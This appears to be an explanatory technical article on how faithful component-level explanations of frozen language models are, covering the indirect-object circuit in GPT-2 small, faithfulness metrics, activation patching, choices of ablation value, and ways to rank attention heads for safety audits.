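# Faithfulness of component-level explanations in audits of frozen language models

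## What an auditor asks of a model's components

A component-level explanation of a language model names parts of the network and states what each one contributes to some behaviour. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Suppose a safety auditor receives a finished model that refuses some requests and grants others that look almost the same. The auditor wants to know which parts produce the refusals, and whether the answer would hold up when tested. If the answer is right, switching those parts off should stop the refusals, and switching off everything else should leave them in place.

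The results of both halves of that test are harder to interpret than they seem. A list of components can pass on one set of prompts and fail on the next. Even a list that keeps passing can come with a wrong account of what the components do.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus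 everything the earlier layers have added.

Attention heads move information between positions. To fill in its output at position i, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with a "key" vector computed at every position up to i. A softmax, which converts scores into positive weights that sum to one, turns the matches into attention weights A_ij. The head then does three multiplications:

- v_j = W_V x_j, the "value" it picks up from the stream x_j at position j
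- r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, the values mixed according to the attention weights
- h_i = W_O r_i, the vector it adds to the stream at position i

An attention head's W_V and W_O matrices, which are fixed once training ends, determine what the head writes. Separate query and key matrices determine where it reads, and an attention map shows only this part of what the head does.

MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's values at that position, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

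Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can remove one head's term and let the rest of the computation run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a component as anything that adds its own contribution to the stream and that an analyst can zero out. But every later component takes the altered stream as input, so removing one term changes many others.

All of this is possible on a frozen model, whose weights stay as the developer delivered them. In a recent example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three models of three to four billion parameters learn to label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar" from a dozen examples in the prompt. They used hooks, pieces of code that intercept activations while the model runs, to record attention patterns, move activations between nearly identical prompts, replace heads' outputs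 with averages and add chosen directions to the residual stream. The weights never changed, so the findings concern the same model that people will use.

An auditor cannot fine-tune a frozen model to see whether a behaviour disappears, or use the kind of pruning described by Kadem and Zheng (2026) in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, in which further training pushes the model to rely on fewer heads. An auditor with only the final weights also cannot see how the behaviour arose. Gao and Gao used other models' saved training checkpoints to study this. Every method above requires access to the activations, so none can be used through an interface that returns only text.

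### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-studied explanation of this kind concerns a simple behaviour in a small, old model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Nobody will audit GPT-2 small for safety, but researchers still test their methods on IOI. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare methods on four models, the largest of which is an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

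Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference measures the model's choice between the two names and does not cover how the model comes to write a name at all.

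The proposed mechanism finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads in seven classes to these three steps. In their numbering, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
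| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
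| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are gone |

The evidence behind these labels is uneven. It is strong for the name movers, which put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name on average. When Wang and colleagues passed a name directly through a name mover's output matrices, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they list checks that they had no time to run.

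In the three-step explanation, "discard the repeated name" describes the result of the S-inhibition heads well but is a poor description of the signal they send. It suggests that they pass along the name to avoid. They do, but they mostly pass along that name's position. Substituting outputs that carried reversed position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the information about the name lowered it only to 1.77.

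This circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. To measure this, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average taken over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped by 13%, or 0.46 from 3.56. All the MLP layers kept running during this test, and removing every MLP after the first leaves the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit's attention heads perform together with MLPs that nobody had explained. The circuit is also less compact than the paper's figure of 1.1% suggests, because that figure counts pairs of heads and token positions. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

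### Convincing explanations and tested ones

A table of named heads can be persuasive without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that human reviewers can only measure plausibility, since a reviewer who could tell how the model works would not need the explanation. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the judge receives a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction, which may be worse than receiving no explanation.

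Attention maps were an early example of explanations that can mislead. Kadem and Zheng recount experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing the predictions, and others in which heads with high attention weights were expendable. Labels on individual heads can also be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They also asked the language model Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments. It listed heads by number and role, and an auditor could not have told from the wording which entries were false. Its duplicate-token heads included 1.4, which is not in the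 circuit, and 2.2, which is a previous-token head.

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that depend on interventions instead. F(X) is the average logit difference when the components in X run normally and the rest are ablated (replaced with uninformative values). M is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∖ means "without".

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit alone does about as well as the model.
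- Completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit. Damage the circuit and the model in the same way, and they still behave alike.
- Minimality: for every component v in C there is some K for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. Each member does some work, at least once certain others are out of the way.

This notion of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. It compares outputs under one kind of damage, so the process behind them must be inferred. It also covers only the second half of the auditor's test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour.

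Completeness is needed as a criterion because models can contain redundant components. If a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task, an explanation that names only one is perfectly faithful. But if that one is removed, the explanation predicts failure while the model still does the task. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where Gong and colleagues found that ablating all three name movers reduces the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because the backups compensate.

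The IOI circuit is not complete by the criteria Wang and colleagues set for it. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the most damaging subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, with no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues also tested a naïve version of the circuit without any backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Ranking the two by faithfulness alone would therefore favour the naïve version, which is the worse explanation because it fails the completeness test more easily.

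The results for minimality were better, since every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value under some choice of K. This criterion may not carry over well to larger models. In Gao and Gao's models, about twenty middle-layer heads write the class of each example sentence into the stream. Together they carry 64–92% of the effect, but none carries more than 5%, and removing six that Gao and Gao had singled out had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. An auditor who tested the twenty or so heads one at a time might conclude that none matters.

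None of the three criteria measures plausibility. Minimality is the easiest to mistake for it because small circuits are pleasant to read, but minimality requires only that each component contribute, and a circuit of ninety heads can meet that requirement.

### What a score of 0.8 means

A raw gap in logits is hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often rescale it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the ratio

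f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the output measure, usually a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond what the fully ablated model already does. A score of 1 means that it matches the full model.

Take some invented numbers. The full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.5. Then

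f(C) = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8

The circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the ablated model and the intact one. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% without subtracting the floor m(∅). Their method would give 2.5 / 3.0, or 83%, for this circuit, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

A higher score is not always better. If the invented circuit had reached 3.5, the formula would give 1.2, which typically happens when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. Such a circuit outperforms the model on the task, so it describes the model less accurately. Mueller and colleagues criticize the literature for using "faithfulness" to mean both finding the parts that help and reproducing what the model does, so they split it into two metrics.

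From a score of 0.8, the auditor learns that the listed components preserve most of the behaviour on these prompts, with this output measure and this ablation method. This is useful, but each of those conditions matters. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested the IOI circuit with other reasonable ablation choices and obtained scores above 100% and below 0%. Even under a fixed method, the circuit matched the model on average but differed greatly from it on many individual prompts.

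The score does not test the roles in the table. Swapping the labels "S-inhibition heads" and "name movers" would leave f(C) unchanged, because the formula takes only a set of components. A perfect score does not guarantee insight either, since the full model scores 1 by definition. Gao and Gao met a subtler version of this problem when they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then copied into the original run everything that later tokens could read from the label positions. The answer flipped by exactly the expected amount, but they set the result aside because it would hold in any transformer.

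Testing the story requires a prediction that follows from the story but not from the score. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should make it less accurate. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect, so the added sentence alone does not explain the change. This is decent evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but weaker evidence for the particular heads because, as Wang and colleagues concede, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. On the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account does not cover. More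 direct tests of single heads also have gaps. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports that a head can be necessary for a behaviour, and can restore it on the same prompt, without its computation carrying over cleanly to other prompts.

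## Choosing the prompts, the output measure and the replacement values

An analyst chooses the prompts, the output measure and the replacement values before scoring any component. Changing one of these choices can turn a circuit's good score into a bad one, even though the model is the same.

### Contrast prompts

Activation patching copies activations from one prompt into a run on another, so it needs prompts in pairs. A pair for the IOI task looks like this:

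- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: "Mary")
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "John")

The two sentences differ in one token, so if a patch changes the output, the patched component must carry something that depends on which name appears twice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the advantage of patching from a matched prompt with the example "The Colosseum is in". Zeroing a component on this prompt might disturb the model's handling of English, of factual statements or of the landmark, and the analyst could not tell which. Replacing the component's activations with those from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

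Patching between two prompts does not reveal components that handle what the prompts have in common. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not components that make the answer a country. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which both prompts of each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies that name to the end of the prompt.

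Different corruptions of the IOI sentence expose different parts of the mechanism. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to the clean sentence above.

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer's name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer's name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
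| Alice and Bob … Carol | Everything that depends on the names |

The choice of which names to corrupt affects which heads an analyst finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected one of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, as in the first row, but nearly every variant of the method detected all three when they corrupted the two names in the opening clause.

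Pairs also have to line up token by token, because patching copies activations position by position. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) substitutes only single-token words and, for some tasks, discards pairs of unequal length. If one prompt is a paraphrase of the other and the answer stays the same, there is no contrast for patching to trace. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) logs a warning when it detects such a pair.

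Some researchers avoid needing a partner prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings (starting vectors) of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that this damages more than the information it is supposed to hide. When they swapped a name instead, the name movers kept their usual attention pattern with the roles reversed. Noise cut the name movers' attention to the correct name from 0.58 to 0.26, close to the 0.21 they gave the other name. It also made head 0.10, which helps with the task, look harmful.

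### Measuring the output

Let r be the correct answer and r′ the wrong one. The usual measures are:

- Probability: P(r)
- Logit difference: logit(r) − logit(r′)
- KL divergence: Σ_t P_clean(t) log(P_clean(t) / P(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary, where P_clean is the clean run's output distribution and P is the distribution under test

Components add to logits, but the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the correct logit multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to 1.5% and a probability of 27% to 73%. A head can therefore seem important or trivial when its effect is measured in probability, depending on the starting probability.

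Probability also hides components that work against the answer, because it cannot fall below zero. After Zhang and Nanda's name swap, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold. With all three names replaced, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative name mover was detected. Logit difference revealed both heads in both experiments.

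Logit difference does not show why the model writes a name at all. It can also make a damaging patch look like a recovery, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly and a patch that breaks the model can lower that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the two answers separately.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution and penalizes a circuit for overshooting the full model's behavior as well as for falling short of it, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is closest to what an auditor ultimately cares about, since a model either refuses or does not. It works poorly for finding components, because it can attribute the whole effect to whichever head happens to push the output past the threshold.

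### Replacement values

An analyst who removes a component's output has to put something in its place. There are four common choices:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt drawn from such a set.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on the prompt's own partner. Many papers count this as resampling.

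Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, even though it looks like the cleanest way to remove a head's output. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the offset and the grammar but remove the signal that a name is repeated. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept that signal, because every such sentence repeats a name.

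Mean and resample ablation can give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation uses the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of different ablations. Suppose a component outputs −2 on half the reference prompts and +2 on the other half, and a later neuron passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average, 0, so the neuron outputs 0. Resampling makes the neuron output 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.

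Any replacement can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributed. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that harms the model least. A constant contains no information about the individual prompt, so any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled values must be spoofing. For the median component on IOI, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as means and 18% as much as resampled activations, so most of the damage measured by these standard ablations came from spoofing. The best constant caused 89% as much damage as counterfactual values, which is a point in favour of well-matched pairs.

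Replacement values that are each natural can still combine into an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts.

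In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such hidden pathways in four models and ran 1.4 million interventions. The obvious check is to measure how far the patched state lies from the nearest normal one. On a pronoun task, this did worse than guessing, because successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal states. The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring, though incomplete. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but that experiment optimized the intervention after ruling out the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Checking for neurons outside their usual range is also unreliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal.

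The replacement values have no fixed order of severity. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation needed more components than mean ablation to preserve performance. A replication of the weight-sparse work, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits. Its author used zero ablation for that reason but later suspected that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits. Choosing a replacement value because it gives the smallest circuit is a bad policy.

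### Patching in two directions

In noising, the analyst replaces a component's values in a clean run with corrupted ones. If the behaviour breaks, it depends on the component's clean values. Denoising is the reverse: the analyst puts clean values into a corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, those values are enough to restore it.

The tests can disagree about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B feeding a third, C, which produces the output. Let every component be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and patch only A:

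| Circuit | Noising A in the clean run | Denoising A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0: behaviour breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0: nothing returns |
| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1: nothing breaks | 1 OR 0 = 1: behaviour returns |

The same holds for B, so denoising alone would miss both inputs of the AND circuit, and noising alone would miss both inputs of the OR circuit. Backup heads create something like an OR in real models. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares patching with weight edits in an idealized model and proves a related result. In that model, whether a component is sufficient and whether it is necessary depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other without further assumptions.

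A successful denoising test can also make a circuit look shorter than it is. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, because its clean value already includes the information the head copied. Noising the head shows that it matters too.

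### How far the scores moved

Miller and colleagues (2024) considered these choices together and tested how much they matter for circuits that researchers already accepted. They identified six ways ablation experiments vary, and the seven earlier studies they surveyed had each used a different combination.

| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues' 87% test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | Heads |
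| What to ablate | Whole outputs (nodes), single connections (edges), full paths (branches) | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

The most surprising IOI result came from ablating edges instead of nodes. Wang and colleagues had described specific connections between heads, but their test left all connections among the circuit's heads intact, including some that the circuit omits. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the omitted connections, the score rose from 87% to nearly 150%. Because a perfectly faithful circuit would score 100%, the circuit Wang and colleagues described is less faithful than the one they tested. Using resampled replacement values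 instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position.

Scores rose with the number of sentences used to compute each mean, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that averages over so few sentences still favour particular wrong names. The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before computing a percentage, or a percentage is computed for each prompt and then averaged. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the first method gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. The second gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second gave substantially higher scores on IOI, where a few individual prompts exceeded 10,000%.

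The second circuit completes Python documentation in a four-layer model without MLPs. In its original test, which resampled whole heads, it gave the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. The score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's heads only at the token positions it specifies. Under edge ablation, the circuit did far better with mean values than with resampled ones, so its discoverers might have trusted it more or less depending on which type of value they had tried.

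The third circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues used resampling instead of means. Guessing would give 33%, and the model scores about the same with everything mean-ablated. Resampling does worse than guessing because the replacement values always come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the model towards that sport. The original work aimed to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so this result does not refute it.

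### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a correct circuit. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings are known. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, whereas resampling its value from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave it out.

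Both circuits are right, but for different tasks, one of which includes working out positions while the other takes them as given. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had earlier used the zero-ablation circuit as the answer key for search algorithms that relied on resampling, and the algorithms scored poorly. When the answer key matched and all three algorithms worked on edges, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

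In the IOI task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include whatever makes the model output a name. Mean ablation over sentences full of names already supplies that context, so the circuit doesn't need to. A reader of the authors' online summary objected that means over ordinary web text would behave much like zeros, and the authors agreed that their wording had been imprecise. A description of a mean-ablation test is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference set.

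Later work has largely accepted this point. Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual input for every prompt in their benchmark because, they write, that input largely defines the task, and Arad and colleagues use the same benchmark's metrics. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only together with a stated patching setting. Other papers test more than one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its zero-ablation experiments with means, and Gong and colleagues try four replacement rules. Gong and colleagues found that ranking heads by single ablations identified backup heads with a score of 0.60 when activations were replaced with zeros and 0.75 when they were replaced with means, where 0.5 is chance. However, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026) noted that researchers often leave the replacement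 value, metric and reference distribution implicit.

### Recommended settings and what to record

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise whenever the prompts allow it, trying several choices of which token to corrupt, and measuring logit difference instead of probability. They also suggest patching single layers before groups of layers, since joint effects can exaggerate how concentrated a behaviour is. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer patching over zero or mean ablation. They search for components with narrow contrasts and confirm a circuit on a wide range of prompts. They also compare several output measures, and trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

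This advice suits IOI better than it suits many audits. Li and Janson point out that good partner prompts may be hard or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. For example, changing a harmful request into a harmless one often also changes the topic and the length. An auditor who cannot find clean pairs can use means or optimized constants instead, but should then expect a different circuit and describe it as the answer to a different question.

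For another team to reproduce a score, and to know which question it answers, an audit report must record:

- the exact model version and all prompts, including templates, the pairing rule and any pairs discarded;
- what differs within each pair and what stays the same;
- the output measure, the answer tokens it compares, their separate logits, and whether averaging came before or after division;
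- the replacement value, with the reference set and the number of prompts behind any mean;
- the level of detail, whether the test cut nodes, edges or paths, and which parts, such as MLP layers, it left running;
- the token positions affected;
- the direction of patching, and whether the test replaced the circuit or everything outside it;
- the scores under at least one other reasonable replacement value and output measure, including any that make the circuit look worse.

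## Ranking attention heads and other components

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons, far too many to study by hand. So after choosing the prompts, output measure and replacement values, an analyst gives every component an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the output. The analyst then looks closely at only the highest-scoring components.

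The scores that take the least compute come from a single ordinary run of the model. The most direct scores require changing a component and running the model again, and gradient methods estimate the results of those extra runs. All of these methods misjudge some components. Underrating a component is worse than overrating it, because a closer test will expose an overrated component after wasting some of the analyst's time, but an underrated one may never get a closer test.

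### Attention weights

Attention weights are almost free, because one forward pass (an ordinary run on a prompt) produces the attention maps of all the heads. On the IOI task, an analyst could score each head by averaging one weight over the prompts:

score = mean of A_ij, where i is the last position and j is the position of "Mary"

The name movers and the negative name movers both score highly, even though the negative ones make the correct answer less likely, because the score contains no information about what a head writes.

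*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) reports mismatches in both directions between heads' attention patterns and the effects of zeroing their outputs in partly trained versions of two small models. Xu compared how strongly heads attended to a particular token with how strongly they attended to random ones, and treated a ratio of 30 as a clear pattern. Early in the training of Pythia 1B, one set of heads attended to the previous token at a ratio of 74, but zeroing their outputs improved the model's predictions. Early in the training of OLMo 1B, the heads that would later attend to the first token had a ratio of only 0.6, yet zeroing them reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random heads did. The OLMo result is weaker because zeroing those heads had much the same effect as zeroing random ones when measured by loss, the standard measure of prediction error.

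### Direct logit attribution

The residual stream is a sum, so the logits also split into one term per component. Let h be the vector that a head adds at the last position, and let u_r and u_r′ be the unembedding vectors of the right and wrong answers. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

DLA(h) = h · (u_r − u_r′) / s

where s is the scale by which the model's final normalization layer divides the stream. The analyst takes s from the intact run and treats it as fixed. In an invented model with a three-dimensional stream, suppose a head adds (2, −0.5, 2), u_r − u_r′ is (1, −2, 0.5) and s is 2. The dot product is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the head adds 2 to the logit difference. One forward pass is enough to score every component this way, including neurons.

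The score covers only the direct path to the output and omits what later components do with the head's output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that components at earlier token positions have no direct effect, because the prediction is computed from the residual stream at the last position. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", so they score zero. The S-inhibition heads write at the last position, but they work mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention, which the score also omits.

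Despite this gap, direct attribution can find heads that attention-based rankings miss. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies questions that a model must answer from the meaning of a passage, without copying the words it attends to. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". An earlier detector for retrieval heads gave a head a higher score when the token it attended to most was also the token the model produced next, so it would miss this head.

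Their method, LOCOS, gives each source position j the score

φ_j = A_ij (u_y · W_O v_j)

where y is the correct answer token. It adds up φ over the relevant passage and subtracts what an equally long stretch of the remaining text contributes on average. For a 20-token passage in a 2,020-token prompt, that means multiplying the total from the other 2,000 tokens by 0.01 before subtracting. In an example with two heads, the first puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes almost nothing in the direction of the answer. The second puts only 0.08 there and has a φ of 1.3. An attention ranking would choose the first head, while LOCOS chooses the second.

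Gema and colleagues ranked heads on one set of questions and ablated the top ones on 800 others. To ablate a head, they replaced its query vector with an average one, which disrupts its attention pattern. On Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the earlier detector's top 50 lowered it to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. The model could still do arithmetic and recall well-known facts, so the ablation had not caused a general loss of ability.

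To test how much of LOCOS's success comes from measuring what heads write, Gema and colleagues built a version that kept the contrast between the passage and the other text but used only attention weights. Ablating its top 50 heads left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148, so about half of the improvement over the earlier detector came from the contrast alone. Across the six models tested, LOCOS did better than the attention-only version on three and about equally well on two. It did worse on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating the top 20 heads left a score of 0.369 for LOCOS and 0.118 for the attention-only version.

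LOCOS also misses indirect effects. Its ten highest-ranked heads included only two of the top ten from activation patching on Qwen3-8B, and three on Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the top heads as collectively important. This evidence would not justify an auditor in calling the highest-scoring head "the retrieval head".

### Heads that activate together

Some analysts look for groups of heads before deciding what the groups might do. Xu's version of this approach has five steps:

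1. On each of 2,000 prompts, record every head's largest attention weight at a chosen position, as a measure of how focused the head is.
2. Replace the weight with +1 if it is above that head's own median and −1 otherwise, so that every head is "on" for half the prompts.
3. Use logistic regression to predict each head's sign from the signs of all the others. The coefficients give a coupling J_ij between each pair of heads.
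4. Cluster the heads by |J_ij| and choose a compact, well-separated cluster.
5. Zero the whole cluster and compare the damage with the damage from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

The first four steps need only one forward pass per prompt, but they cannot show that a group of heads matters. Heads may become focused on the same prompts because something earlier in the model affects them all. The fifth step, which Xu calls "closure", takes seven runs per prompt: one with the model intact, one with the cluster removed, and five with random sets removed instead. Xu also used existing labels for the heads' attention patterns to choose among possible clusters, so the procedure is less neutral about function than it appears.

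| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss, cluster | Change in loss, random sets | Change in correct token's logit, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, prompts used to find the cluster | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
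| OLMoE, natural, other prompts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

Xu counts all four tests on Pythia and OLMo as passes, though the synthetic Pythia test only weakly. The best evidence comes from OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4% after ablation. The synthetic prompts test whether a model continues a repeated pattern, but OLMo did this correctly only 1% of the time before any ablation, so there was little behaviour to explain. The clusters in the natural-text tests are in the first few layers, and Xu reports drawing random sets from the same layers only for the synthetic tests, so some of the apparent effect on natural text could come from early layers being important in general.

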